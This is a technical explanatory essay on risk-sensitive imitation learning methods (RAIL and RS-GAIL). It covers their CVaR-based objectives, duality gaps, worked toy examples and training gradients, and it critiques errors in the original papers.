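| Learner | Reweighted frequency of the two actions | Original weighting | Lacotte and colleagues' weighting |
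|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| Repeating | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.183 | 0.271 |

Every episode of the balanced policy contains each action once, so giving some episodes more weight doesn't change its measure. Some episodes of the independent policy contain the same action twice, and giving those more weight moves its measure away from the demonstrator's. A perfect copy of an independent demonstrator therefore has a positive loss, while the balanced policy has zero loss even though it behaves differently from that demonstrator. If the demonstrator is repeating, the perfect copy has the largest loss of the three policies.

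A positive loss changes the learner's policy only if the learner has a better one available. A memoryless learner doesn't have one here, for the same reason as in the previous section, so it settles on the independent policy and the loss stays positive. A learner with memory could switch to the balanced policy and stop imitating the variation in the demonstrations.

If trajectory cost has a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, and for the worst tenth that constant is about 1.75. Santara and colleagues therefore argue in the conference abstract that RAIL is useful even where GAIL's costs have no heavy tail, since it also helps to reduce the mean and the spread. Reducing the spread is a benefit if the learner's mistakes cause it, but makes the imitation less faithful if the demonstrator's costs vary just as much. The training penalty applies to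 the spread of the learned cost, which may differ from that of the true cost.

### The order of the minimum and the maximum

These results assume that CVaR is recomputed for each discriminator $D$, with $\nu$ chosen after $D$. Lacotte and colleagues write RAIL this way. In the published objective, however, $\nu$ is part of the outer minimisation, so the discriminator is optimised for a fixed $\nu$. Santara and colleagues treat the two orders as equivalent, but the orders are not equivalent once the objective includes GAIL's terms.

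With $\nu$ fixed, the discriminator can raise all its outputs until every episode's cost exceeds $\nu$, or lower them until none does. Either way, the penalty no longer separates the worst episodes from the rest. In the two-step task, the best fixed $\nu$ is about −0.86, and the discriminator's best responses are to output 0.5 everywhere or 0.75 everywhere. The balanced, independent and repeating policies then all have the same loss.

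The same argument shows that, for fixed-length episodes with $c=\log D$ and no entropy term, a perfect copy of a memoryless demonstrator is always among the best policies under the published order. Solving the objective exactly as printed would give the learner no reason to reduce its detours. The intended risk aversion depends on $\nu$ tracking the VaR of the current discriminator. The training procedure updates $\nu$ along with the two networks to try to keep it close to that value.

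### When CVaR becomes the mean

Santara and colleagues write that RAIL turns into GAIL in the risk-neutral case, where the tail includes every trajectory. CVaR is then the mean, but the penalty doesn't disappear. With $c=\log D$, the objective becomes

$$-H(\pi)+(1+\lambda)E_\pi[\log D]+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)].$$

This objective adds $\lambda E_\pi[\log D]$ to GAIL's, so the two are equal only if $\lambda=0$. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same value for AIRL, a related method. RAIL's extra term changes the output to $(1+\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$, or 0.6 at $\lambda=0.5$. An output above 0.5 during RAIL's training is therefore not in itself a sign that the learner has failed to match the demonstrator.

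RAIL may still have the same best policy as GAIL. If all episodes have the same length and the entropy term is left out, both objectives are smallest when the learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. With the entropy term, RAIL's extra weight on $\log D$ makes the policy's randomness count for relatively less. If the policy affects episode length, the extra term also strengthens GAIL's existing incentive for longer episodes. Near a perfect match, one more undiscounted step lowers GAIL's objective by about 0.69 and RAIL's, at $\lambda=0.5$, by about 0.77.

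Lacotte and colleagues' version comes closer to the claimed limit. When CVaR becomes the mean, a factor of $1+\lambda$ multiplies both of GAIL's logarithmic terms. Dividing the whole objective by this factor gives GAIL with an entropy weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$.

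## How does RS-GAIL compare the learner's tail with the demonstrator's?

RS-GAIL reweights the demonstrator's episodes in the same way as the learner's, so a learner that faithfully copies the demonstrator has no loss, even if the demonstrator's results vary between episodes. Lacotte and colleagues derive this comparison from a constrained problem in several steps, some of which change what the learner has to achieve.

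### The constrained problem

If the learner knew the true cost function, it could solve

$$\min_\pi\; E[C^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}).$$

This asks for the lowest mean cost among policies whose tail is no worse than the demonstrator's. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\min_\pi\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\; E[C^\pi]-E[C^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E})\big).$$

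If the learner's tail is worse, the expression grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. If the tail is no worse, the supremum is at $\lambda=0$, which leaves only the gap in mean cost. The two problems therefore have the same solutions.

Lacotte and colleagues remark that the demonstrator solves both. The demonstrator always satisfies the constraint, but solves the problem only if no other policy has a lower mean cost and a tail that is no worse. In the earlier two-step task, a policy that always takes the free action has a mean and a CVaR of 0, so none of the balanced, independent and repeating demonstrators solves the problem. The remark holds for a demonstrator who minimises mean cost plus some multiple of CVaR, since any policy with a lower mean and no worse tail would have a lower total. The remark therefore assumes a demonstrator who is already optimal in this or a similar sense.

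### Requiring the comparison to hold for every cost function

The learner doesn't know the true cost, so Lacotte and colleagues replace it with the cost function $f$ under which the learner compares worst:

$$\min_\pi\sup_f\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\; E[C_f^\pi]-E[C_f^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^\pi)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi_E})\big).$$

Here $C_f^\pi$ is the trajectory cost under $f$, which can be any function of state and action. GAIL also guards against every such $f$, but with a tail constraint this requirement is much stricter than the one in the original problem.

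Under the true cost, the learner was free to do better than the demonstrator. Now a learner with a lower mean than the demonstrator under $f$ has a higher mean under $-f$, and scaling up the cost makes that gap arbitrarily large, so the supremum is finite only if the two occupancy measures are equal. The tail condition also has to hold under both $f$ and $-f$. The costliest episodes under $-f$ are the cheapest under $f$, so the learner's worst episodes cannot be worse on average than the demonstrator's, and its best episodes cannot be better. The value is 0 for a policy that meets all these conditions and infinite for any other.

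If the learner and demonstrator are both memoryless, equal occupancy measures imply that they are the same policy, so the tail condition adds no constraint. If the demonstrator is the balanced policy, no memoryless learner has a finite value. The only memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure is the independent policy, and its tail is worse.

Lazzati and Metelli restate the problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and an infinite penalty whenever the learner's CVaR is worse than the demonstrator's under any of these rewards. Bounding the rewards keeps the mean gap finite but doesn't relax the tail condition, because even a tiny shortfall triggers the infinite penalty.

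### Exchanging λ and the policy

In the problem as it stands, $\lambda$ responds to the policy. Lacotte and colleagues reverse the order, so that $\lambda$ comes first and the policy responds to it:

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\min_\pi\sup_f\;E[C_f^\pi]-E[C_f^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^\pi)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi_E})\big).$$

The exchange is convenient because, for a fixed $\lambda$, the remaining problem looks like GAIL. But the exchange can lower the value, and the difference is called the duality gap. Lacotte and colleagues cite a standard relaxation procedure for it but do not prove that the gap is zero.

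A driving example with a known cost shows how a gap arises. A safe road always costs 3. A fast road costs 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The tail fraction is 0.5, and the demonstrator takes the fast road on 20 per cent of days.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR | Mean + CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Always fast | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Demonstrator | 2.8 | 3.56 | 6.36 |

The demonstrator solves the constrained problem here, because any policy that takes the fast road more often has a CVaR above 3.56. Yet no value of $\lambda$ makes the demonstrator's policy the best choice. The fast road has the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the safe road does when $\lambda$ is above 1. At $\lambda=1$ the two roads tie, and their total is lower than the demonstrator's by 0.36, which is the duality gap.

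No such gap would occur if the constraint were on a mean. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* for bounded rewards, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack. Their proof uses the fact that the set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. Expected values are linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy's expected values are also the averages of theirs. CVaR does not average this way. A driver who takes the fast road on half of all days has a mean cost of 2.5, midway between the two roads, but a CVaR of 4.4, higher than on either road alone. The worst half of this driver's days includes all the accidents on the fast road and most of the days on the safe road, but none of the days with zero cost.

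Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, used the same relaxation for problems with a known cost and a CVaR constraint. They proved that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, again assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. In the driving example at $\lambda\approx0.36$, a local method could stop at the demonstrator's policy because small changes to it leave the total unchanged at about 4.07, even though always taking the fast road gives a lower total of about 3.43.

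Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, argue that such work does not show a meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its relaxation. They prove that a partial relaxation is exact for a different risk measure, under conditions similar to Paternain and colleagues'. This risk measure applies CVaR to single-step rewards, weighted by the occupancy measure, instead of to the total over an episode. It would not help RS-GAIL, because the balanced, independent and repeating policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same risk in this sense.

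In imitation, the cost is the worst case over a set that includes the zero function, so no policy has a value below 0. An exact copy of the demonstrator has a value of 0 for every $\lambda$. If the learner can copy the demonstrator, both orders therefore give 0 and there is no gap. This argument does not cover a learner that lacks the demonstrator's memory, or the objective with an entropy term. Even when the gap is zero, the two problems can have different solutions, as the two-step task will show.

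### The regularised objective

Two more terms complete the method. As in GAIL, Lacotte and colleagues reward the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$ and subtract a penalty $\psi(f)$ on the cost function. The result is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+L_\lambda(\pi,\pi_E),$$

$$L_\lambda(\pi,\pi_E)=\sup_f\;(1+\lambda)\big(\rho(C_f^\pi)-\rho(C_f^{\pi_E})\big)-\psi(f),$$

where $\rho$ is the mean-CVaR from the previous section, so $(1+\lambda)\rho$ is the mean plus $\lambda$ times CVaR. At $\lambda=0$ this is the general form of GAIL.

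Without the penalty $\psi$, the loss would be infinite for any policy whose mean-CVaR is higher than the demonstrator's under even one cost function. Avoiding an infinite loss with a finite dataset would be as impractical as exact matching. With the penalty, the loss is finite and grows gradually with the mismatch.

The penalty has a firmer basis in GAIL, because Ho and Ermon proved a link between it and two-stage inverse reinforcement learning. Their proof relies on expected cost being linear in the occupancy measure, which CVaR is not. Lacotte and colleagues do not prove a similar result for RS-GAIL, so it is best understood as a worst-case comparison rather than a one-step equivalent of a two-stage method.

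### The loss as a distance between two sets

Theorem 1 of the paper converts this comparison of costs into a comparison of behaviour. In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary multiplies each trajectory's probability by a weight $\zeta(\tau)$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$. For mean-CVaR the weights become

$$\xi(\tau)=\frac{1+\lambda\zeta(\tau)}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ and a tail fraction of 0.5, they lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so no episode loses more than half of its probability. Each valid choice of weights yields a reweighted occupancy measure. Let $\mathcal D^\pi$ be the set of all those the learner's episodes can yield, and $\mathcal D^{\pi_E}$ the demonstrator's set. The theorem states that, for a convex penalty $\psi$,

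$$L_\lambda(\pi,\pi_E)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal D^\pi}\;\inf_{d'\in\mathcal D^{\pi_E}}\;\psi^*\big((1+\lambda)(d-d')\big).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, defined as

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_f\Big\{\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)f(s,a)-\psi(f)\Big\}.$$

It measures how much extra cost the mismatch $x$ can cause once the penalty on $f$ has been paid.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write each mean-CVaR in its dual form. The learner's becomes a maximum of $\sum d(s,a)f(s,a)$ over $d\in\mathcal D^\pi$. The demonstrator's is also a maximum, but it enters with a minus sign and so becomes a minimum over $d'\in\mathcal D^{\pi_E}$.
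2. Move the supremum over $f$ inside. It can pass the supremum over $d$ freely. Passing the infimum over $d'$ needs a minimax theorem, which applies because the expression is linear in $d'$ and concave in $f$, and because the demonstrator's set is convex and compact.
3. Recognise the remaining supremum over $f$ as the definition of $\psi^*$.

When $\lambda=0$, every weight is 1 and each set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure. The formula then reduces to Ho and Ermon's result for GAIL, $\psi^*(d^\pi-d^{\pi_E})$.

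### Three choices of penalty

The simplest penalty is zero for cost functions between −1 and 1 and infinite for all others. The loss is then

$$L_\lambda=2(1+\lambda)\sup_{d\in\mathcal D^\pi}\inf_{d'\in\mathcal D^{\pi_E}}\|d-d'\|_{TV},$$

where the total variation distance $\|d-d'\|_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences. Lacotte and colleagues use this version only as an illustration.

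For W-RS-GAIL, the penalty is zero for cost functions in $\mathcal F_1$, the set behind the Wasserstein distance, and infinite for the rest. That distance then replaces total variation:

$$L_\lambda=(1+\lambda)\sup_{d\in\mathcal D^\pi}\inf_{d'\in\mathcal D^{\pi_E}}W(d,d').$$

JS-RS-GAIL takes more work. GAIL's penalty cancels the demonstrator's expected cost and puts the classifier term $\log(1-D)$ in its place. Lacotte and colleagues do the same with mean-CVaR. For negative cost functions, their penalty is

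$$\psi(f)=(1+\lambda)\big(\rho(G_f^{\pi_E})-\rho(C_f^{\pi_E})\big),$$

where $G_f$ is the trajectory cost when each step costs $-\log(1-e^{f(s,a)})$. Other cost functions have an infinite penalty. Substituting this into the loss cancels $\rho(C_f^{\pi_E})$, and writing $f=\log D$ gives their Theorem 2:

$$L_\lambda=(1+\lambda)\sup_D\Big\{\rho\big(C_{\log D}^{\pi}\big)-\rho\big(C_{-\log(1-D)}^{\pi_E}\big)\Big\}.$$

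RAIL, as Lacotte and colleagues formulate it, differs from RS-GAIL only in the second term, which uses the demonstrator's mean instead of the mean-CVaR.

The two terms use different costs, $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$, which can rank the same episodes in opposite orders, as in the previous section. The learner's tail could therefore contain different kinds of episodes from the demonstrator's. W-RS-GAIL avoids this problem because it applies the same cost function to both policies.

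The formula in terms of sets shows that the comparison still makes sense. For measures scaled to a total of one, it is

$$L_\lambda=(1+\lambda)\Big(\sup_{d\in\mathcal D^\pi}\inf_{d'\in\mathcal D^{\pi_E}}D_{JS}(d,d')-\log4\Big),$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, again without the factor of one half. An exact copy of the demonstrator has the lowest possible loss, since every $d$ in its set has an identical $d'$ to pair with. The main text of the paper defines the divergence as the classifier score, which already includes the $-\log4$, and the appendix writes the constant out.

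This version doesn't follow from Theorem 1, which requires a convex penalty. The penalty here isn't convex, although Lacotte and colleagues state in their appendix that it is. Suppose a one-step demonstrator picks each of two actions half the time, with a tail fraction of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$. The penalty is 3.26 when the actions cost −2 and −1, and also when they cost −1 and −2. Halfway between, where both cost −1.5, a convex function could be at most 3.26, but the penalty is 3.50. The result still holds because Lacotte and colleagues prove Theorem 2 directly. After the cancellation, the remaining expression is concave in $f$ and linear in the demonstrator's reweighted measure, which is enough for the minimax step.

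### A distance that runs one way

All three versions compute the largest distance from any measure in the learner's set to its nearest measure in the demonstrator's set. Measures in the demonstrator's set that are far from everything in the learner's set don't increase the loss. With total variation and Wasserstein distance, the loss is therefore zero exactly when the learner's set lies inside the demonstrator's. The Jensen-Shannon loss is at its minimum under the same condition.

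The learner's mean-CVaR under a cost function $f$ is the largest value of $\sum d(s,a)f(s,a)$ over the measures $d$ in its set. If that set lies inside the demonstrator's, the learner's maximum can't be higher, whatever $f$ is. If some measure $d$ in the learner's set lies outside the demonstrator's, then some cost function gives $d$ a higher total than any measure in the demonstrator's set, because that set is closed and convex. Zero loss therefore means that the learner is no riskier than the demonstrator under any cost function, though it may be less risky.

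Lacotte and colleagues aim for a learner that does at least as well as the demonstrator, and the formula fits that goal better than it fits their description of the method as "matching" the two sets. Matching suggests equality, which would require a second term for the distance from the demonstrator's set to the learner's.

A learner that reduces risk can still have a nonzero loss, however, because the condition covers every cost function. In the earlier example of the driver who takes a detour on one day in ten, with $\lambda=0.5$ and a tail fraction of 0.1, RAIL's best learner halved the number of detours. The detour rates in the demonstrator's reweighted set run from about 0.07 to 0.4, while those in this learner's set run from about 0.03 to 0.2, so part of the learner's set lies outside the demonstrator's. Under a cost function that penalises the usual route, this learner is riskier than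 the demonstrator. Only a learner that takes the detour on exactly one day in ten has zero loss.

### Three methods on the two-step task

The two-step task allows a one-way gap because a learner can vary less than the demonstrator without changing how often it takes each action. Every episode contains two actions, so the expected number of costly ones describes a reweighted measure completely. Consider pure CVaR first, at a tail fraction of 0.5, without the mean term. The sets are:

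- {1} for the balanced policy, because every episode contains one costly action.
- [0.5, 1.5] for the independent policy, whose lowest half of episodes averages 0.5 costly actions and whose highest half averages 1.5.
- [0, 2] for the repeating policy, which takes the costly action twice or not at all.

If the two actions are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance between two measures is the difference between these counts. (Total variation gives the same number.) GAIL compares the ordinary measures, which are all 1. RAIL compares the learner's set with the demonstrator's ordinary measure, so the demonstrator makes no difference to the result. RS-GAIL compares the two sets. To isolate these choices, the table applies the same distance to all three methods:

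| Learner | GAIL, any demonstrator | RAIL, any demonstrator | RS-GAIL, balanced demonstrator | RS-GAIL, independent demonstrator | RS-GAIL, repeating demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

As before, GAIL can't distinguish the learners, and RAIL penalises any variation in them. Under RS-GAIL, an exact copy always has a distance of zero, and so does a learner that varies less than the demonstrator, which is why the balanced learner has zeros throughout. RS-GAIL therefore doesn't penalise a learner for failing to reproduce the good days and bad days of a repeating demonstrator.

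For the same learner, $\lambda$ and tail fraction, RS-GAIL's loss is never higher than that of Lacotte and colleagues' version of RAIL. This is because the demonstrator's reweighted set includes its ordinary measure, which RAIL uses, and may also include a closer one. RAIL and RS-GAIL agree when the demonstrator is balanced, since reweighting doesn't change its measure.

### What the mean term adds

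Pure CVaR is too permissive. A learner that always takes the costly action has the set {2}, which lies inside the repeating demonstrator's [0, 2], so it has zero loss even though its mean cost is twice the demonstrator's. This happens because the worst half of the demonstrator's episodes are as bad as the learner's, and pure CVaR doesn't count the other half.

The mean term in mean-CVaR restricts this by shrinking the sets. At $\lambda=1$, every reweighted measure is halfway between the ordinary measure and a pure CVaR one, so the sets become {1}, [0.75, 1.25] and [0.5, 1.5]. The learner that always takes the costly action still has {2}, which is now 0.5 outside the repeating demonstrator's set. Multiplying this distance by $1+\lambda=2$ gives a Wasserstein loss of 1, which equals the learner's excess in mean cost.

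For the three original learners, the distances at $\lambda=1$ are half of those in the table, so multiplying by the factor of 2 makes their Wasserstein losses equal to the pure CVaR distances. The Jensen-Shannon losses are smaller but rank the learners in the same order. With a balanced demonstrator, the losses are the same as under Lacotte and colleagues' version of RAIL. With an independent demonstrator, the repeating learner's loss above the minimum falls to 0.073 under JS-RS-GAIL but stays at 0.271 under RAIL.

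Even with the mean term, a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee the demonstrator's average cost. Suppose a memoryless learner imitates the repeating demonstrator and takes the costly action with probability $q$ at each step. For $q$ near one half, its mean cost is $2q$ and its CVaR is $1+2q^2$, compared with 1 and 2 for the demonstrator. At $\lambda=1$, the sum of the two is no higher than the demonstrator's as long as

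$$2q+1+2q^2\le3,$$

which holds up to $q\approx0.62$. By symmetry, the opposite cost function rules out values below about 0.38. Every $q$ between these limits has zero loss. At the upper limit the learner has a mean cost of 1.24 and a CVaR of 1.76, so its lower tail compensates for a worse average.

In the original order, $\lambda$ could be set to 0 in response to such a learner, which exposes the gap in the mean, so only $q=0.5$ would have a finite value. GAIL, which uses only the mean, would also give $q=0.5$. After $\lambda$ and the policy are exchanged, $\lambda$ is fixed before the learner chooses, and a range of policies is equally good. The entropy term breaks the tie in favour of $q=0.5$ because a fair coin is the most random choice, but it does not generally restore the demonstrator's average.

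The outer supremum over $\lambda$ doesn't solve this problem. If there is no entropy term and the learner can copy the demonstrator, the best loss in the total variation and Wasserstein versions is 0 for every $\lambda$, so every $\lambda$ attains the supremum. In the Jensen-Shannon version, the best loss is $-(1+\lambda)\log4$ for measures scaled to a total of one, which is highest at $\lambda=0$, where the method is plain GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues instead try a few values of $\lambda$ in a grid search, so in practice the user chooses the weight on the tail.

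## How are the tail objectives trained from sampled trajectories?

RAIL and RS-GAIL keep GAIL's training loop, which alternates between a discriminator step and a policy step, and add a CVaR term to both steps. The gradients of this term depend only on trajectories in the tail, so an algorithm must run many episodes to get a few that contribute to them.

### Three gradients

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $w$ those of the discriminator, and $C_w(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\log D_w(s_t,a_t)$ the learned cost of a trajectory. The CVaR term for the learner is

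$$H(\theta,w,\nu)=\nu+\frac1\alpha E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(C_w(\tau)-\nu)^+\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\nu}=1-\frac{P(C_w>\nu)}{\alpha}.$$

Gradient descent therefore moves $\nu$ towards VaR.

A change in the discriminator leaves the probability of each trajectory alone and alters only its cost. Trajectories below $\nu$ have no excess cost, and a tiny change doesn't give them any, so they drop out:

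$$\nabla_w H=\frac1\alpha E\Big[\mathbf 1\{C_w(\tau)>\nu\}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_w\log D_w(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for trajectories in the tail and 0 for the rest, so every trajectory in the tail has the same weight.

A change in the policy does the opposite. It leaves the costs alone and alters the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum in which only the terms $\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ depend on $\theta$. This gives

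$$\nabla_\theta H=\frac1\alpha E\Big[(C_w(\tau)-\nu)^+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient doesn't contain the environment's transition probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need them. Gradient descent makes the actions in tail trajectories less likely, in proportion to how far each trajectory's cost exceeds $\nu$. A trajectory with a cost just above $\nu$ has almost no weight, because replacing it with one at $\nu$ would barely lower CVaR.

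The last two formulas treat $\nu$ as fixed, although VaR moves when the policy or the discriminator changes. This doesn't affect the gradient when $\nu$ equals VaR, because the derivative with respect to $\nu$ is zero there. Lacotte and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, under an assumption that rules out ties at VaR. For the Wasserstein version, their appendix mistakenly gives the policy gradient of CVaR as the gradient of the whole mean-CVaR. With the mean included, the weight on a trajectory is $C_w(\tau)+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C_w(\tau)-\nu)^+$, divided by $1+\lambda$.

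### One iteration with 100 trajectories

In practice, batch averages replace the expectations. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluates a policy on 100 episodes and estimates CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1 as the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes.

Suppose the learner has run 100 trajectories and their learned costs happen to be −100, −99 and so on up to −1. (Costs built from $\log D$ are always negative, so −1 is the worst.) With $\lambda=0.5$, the two tail fractions give:

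| | Tail fraction 0.3 | Tail fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in the tail | 30 | 10 |
| VaR estimate | −31 | −11 |
| CVaR estimate | −15.5 | −5.5 |
| Discriminator step: weight of a tail trajectory, if others have 1 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Policy step: trajectories that supply about half of the CVaR term's weight | 9 | 3 |

The discriminator weight is again $1+\lambda/\alpha$. The total weight is 150 in both columns, so a smaller tail fraction concentrates the same extra weight on fewer trajectories. The policy step concentrates the extra weight further because its weights grow with the excess cost.

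The other trajectories still affect training because GAIL's term uses all 100 in both steps. In RS-GAIL, but not in RAIL, the discriminator step also sorts the demonstrations and gives their tail the same extra weight. Neither method uses the demonstrations in the policy step, because changing the learner's policy doesn't affect them.

### The error in RAIL's discriminator gradient

Santara and colleagues derive the policy gradient and the gradient for $\nu$ correctly, but Lacotte and colleagues noticed that their discriminator gradient contains a scalar where it should not. The derivation applies the chain rule, first differentiating the trajectory cost with respect to the step cost $c$ and then differentiating $c$ with respect to the discriminator. For the first part, equation A.3 of the paper gives

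$$\nabla_c\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t=\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the length of the trajectory. This would be right if $c$ were a single number, the same at every step. But $c$ is a function with a separate value for each state-action pair, so the derivative needs a separate entry for each pair:

$$\frac{\partial C(\tau)}{\partial c(s,a)}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}.$$

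Each entry is the discounted number of times that the trajectory visits the pair. If a driver brakes hard once and cruises nine times in an undiscounted ten-step trajectory, the entries are 1 and 9. The published formula gives only their sum, 10, which doesn't show where the discriminator should raise its output. For a neural network, the correct gradient of the CVaR term is

$$\nabla_w H=\frac1\alpha E\Big[\mathbf 1\{C_w(\tau)>\nu\}\sum_t\gamma^t\,c'\big(D_w(s_t,a_t)\big)\,\nabla_w D_w(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

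which becomes the earlier formula when $c=\log D$.

Lacotte and colleagues used a corrected gradient in their own implementation of RAIL. It isn't clear whether the mistake in the printed formula affected the original results. The original code would have contained the mistake if it followed that formula, but not if it used automatic differentiation of the objective.

### The two training loops

The loops differ mainly in how they find VaR:

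| | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's VaR | A trained parameter $\nu$, with learning rate 0.01 | Estimated afresh from each batch |
| Demonstrator's VaR | Not needed | Estimated from the demonstrations |
| Policy step | Trust region step that includes the CVaR gradient | The same, or a plain policy gradient |
| Tail fraction | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the task | 0.5 or 0.05, depending on the task |
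| Demonstrations | 18 to 240 | 100 |
| GAIL pre-training | None reported | 100 iterations for the JS version, none for the Wasserstein version |

RAIL's approach smooths out noise between batches, but $\nu$ can move only slowly. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the derivative lies between −9 and 1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 one update can raise $\nu$ by at most 0.09 or lower it by at most 0.01. If $c=\log D$ and the discriminator's output rises from 0.5 to 0.55 at every step of an undiscounted 100-step episode, the trajectory cost rises by about 9.5, and $\nu$ takes more than 100 iterations to catch up. If the cost fell by the same amount, $\nu$ would take about 950 iterations. Santara and colleagues trained for only 200 to 1,500 iterations in total.

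RAIL focuses on the worst tenth of trajectories only if $\nu$ stays near VaR. If $\nu$ is above every trajectory cost, the method reduces to GAIL, and if it is below every cost, the CVaR term penalises only the mean cost. Santara and colleagues don't report the starting value of $\nu$ or how closely it followed VaR.

RS-GAIL computes a new VaR estimate from each batch, so its estimate can't lag in this way. But the printed algorithm estimates VaR before the discriminator step, then uses the updated discriminator in the policy step. Re-sorting the same trajectories by their new costs would update the estimate without running more episodes.

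For the policy step, Lacotte and colleagues tried the trust region method and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. On the two simulated walking and hopping robots, only the trust region method gave good results, which they attribute to the high variance of REINFORCE's gradients. The trust region limits the damage from one bad gradient, but it doesn't remove the noise. The step length depends mainly on how much the action probabilities are allowed to change, so a gradient dominated by a few unusual trajectories can still produce a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

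Pre-training with GAIL gives RAIL and the JS version of RS-GAIL a reasonable policy before the CVaR term is added, which helps them avoid poor local minima. Lacotte and colleagues saw no benefit from pre-training the Wasserstein version.

RS-GAIL replaces the supremum over $\lambda$ in its objective with a grid of values, which imply very different amounts of risk aversion. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a tail fraction of 0.3, a tail trajectory has 2.67 times the weight of a non-tail trajectory in the discriminator step. With $\lambda=0.05$, the value used for the two robots, the ratio is only 1.17. RAIL's published settings give tail trajectories between 3.5 and 8.5 times the weight of others.

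The Wasserstein version also has to keep the learned cost from changing too steeply between similar state-action pairs. Lacotte and colleagues do this by clipping the network's weights to between −0.05 and 0.05. Clipping limits the slope, but the limit depends on the size of the network and need not be 1, so the result is only roughly a Wasserstein distance. Clipping also restricts which costs the network can represent. The last hidden layer has 32 units with outputs between −1 and 1, so together they can add at most 1.6 to the cost of a step. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that this inflexibility hurt the Wasserstein version, and they used larger networks for it than for the others.

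### Why tail estimates need so much data

A sampled trajectory has a probability of $\alpha$ of landing in the tail, and the estimator multiplies the contribution of each tail trajectory by $1/\alpha$. The two factors cancel in the average, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so the true gradient doesn't grow just because the tail is rare. The noise does grow, because squaring the contribution gives a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, and multiplying by the probability $\alpha$ leaves $1/\alpha$. If tail trajectories are equally varied at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, an algorithm needs 300 trajectories at 0.1 to match the precision of 100 at 0.3.

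Small batches also underestimate CVaR on average. Suppose one episode in ten has a cost of 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the true CVaR at 0.1 is 100. A batch of 100 episodes with seven bad ones gives an estimate of 70, but a batch with thirteen still gives 100. The estimate can never exceed 100, and it averages about 88.

The same problem affects the demonstrator's tail in RS-GAIL, and further training does not fix it because the demonstrations stay the same. The learner's errors partly average out because it runs new episodes in every iteration. In the example, sets of 20 demonstrations would give an estimate of 74 on average. A learner that copied the demonstrator perfectly and ran 100 episodes per iteration would then appear riskier, at 88. The discriminator can make this worse because it is trained to find costs that widen the gap and can fit chance differences between the two samples.

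Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, compared with the 1 to 20 they cite for GAIL, and explain that tail criteria need more data. With 100 trajectories on each side, the downward bias is the same for a perfect copy and its demonstrator, but only 30 demonstrations are in the tail at their tail fraction. Santara and colleagues had 25 demonstrations on three of their five tasks, which would put only two or three in the tail at a tail fraction of 0.1. The small number doesn't matter for RAIL because its objective doesn't use the demonstrator's tail.

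### A tail that moves with the discriminator

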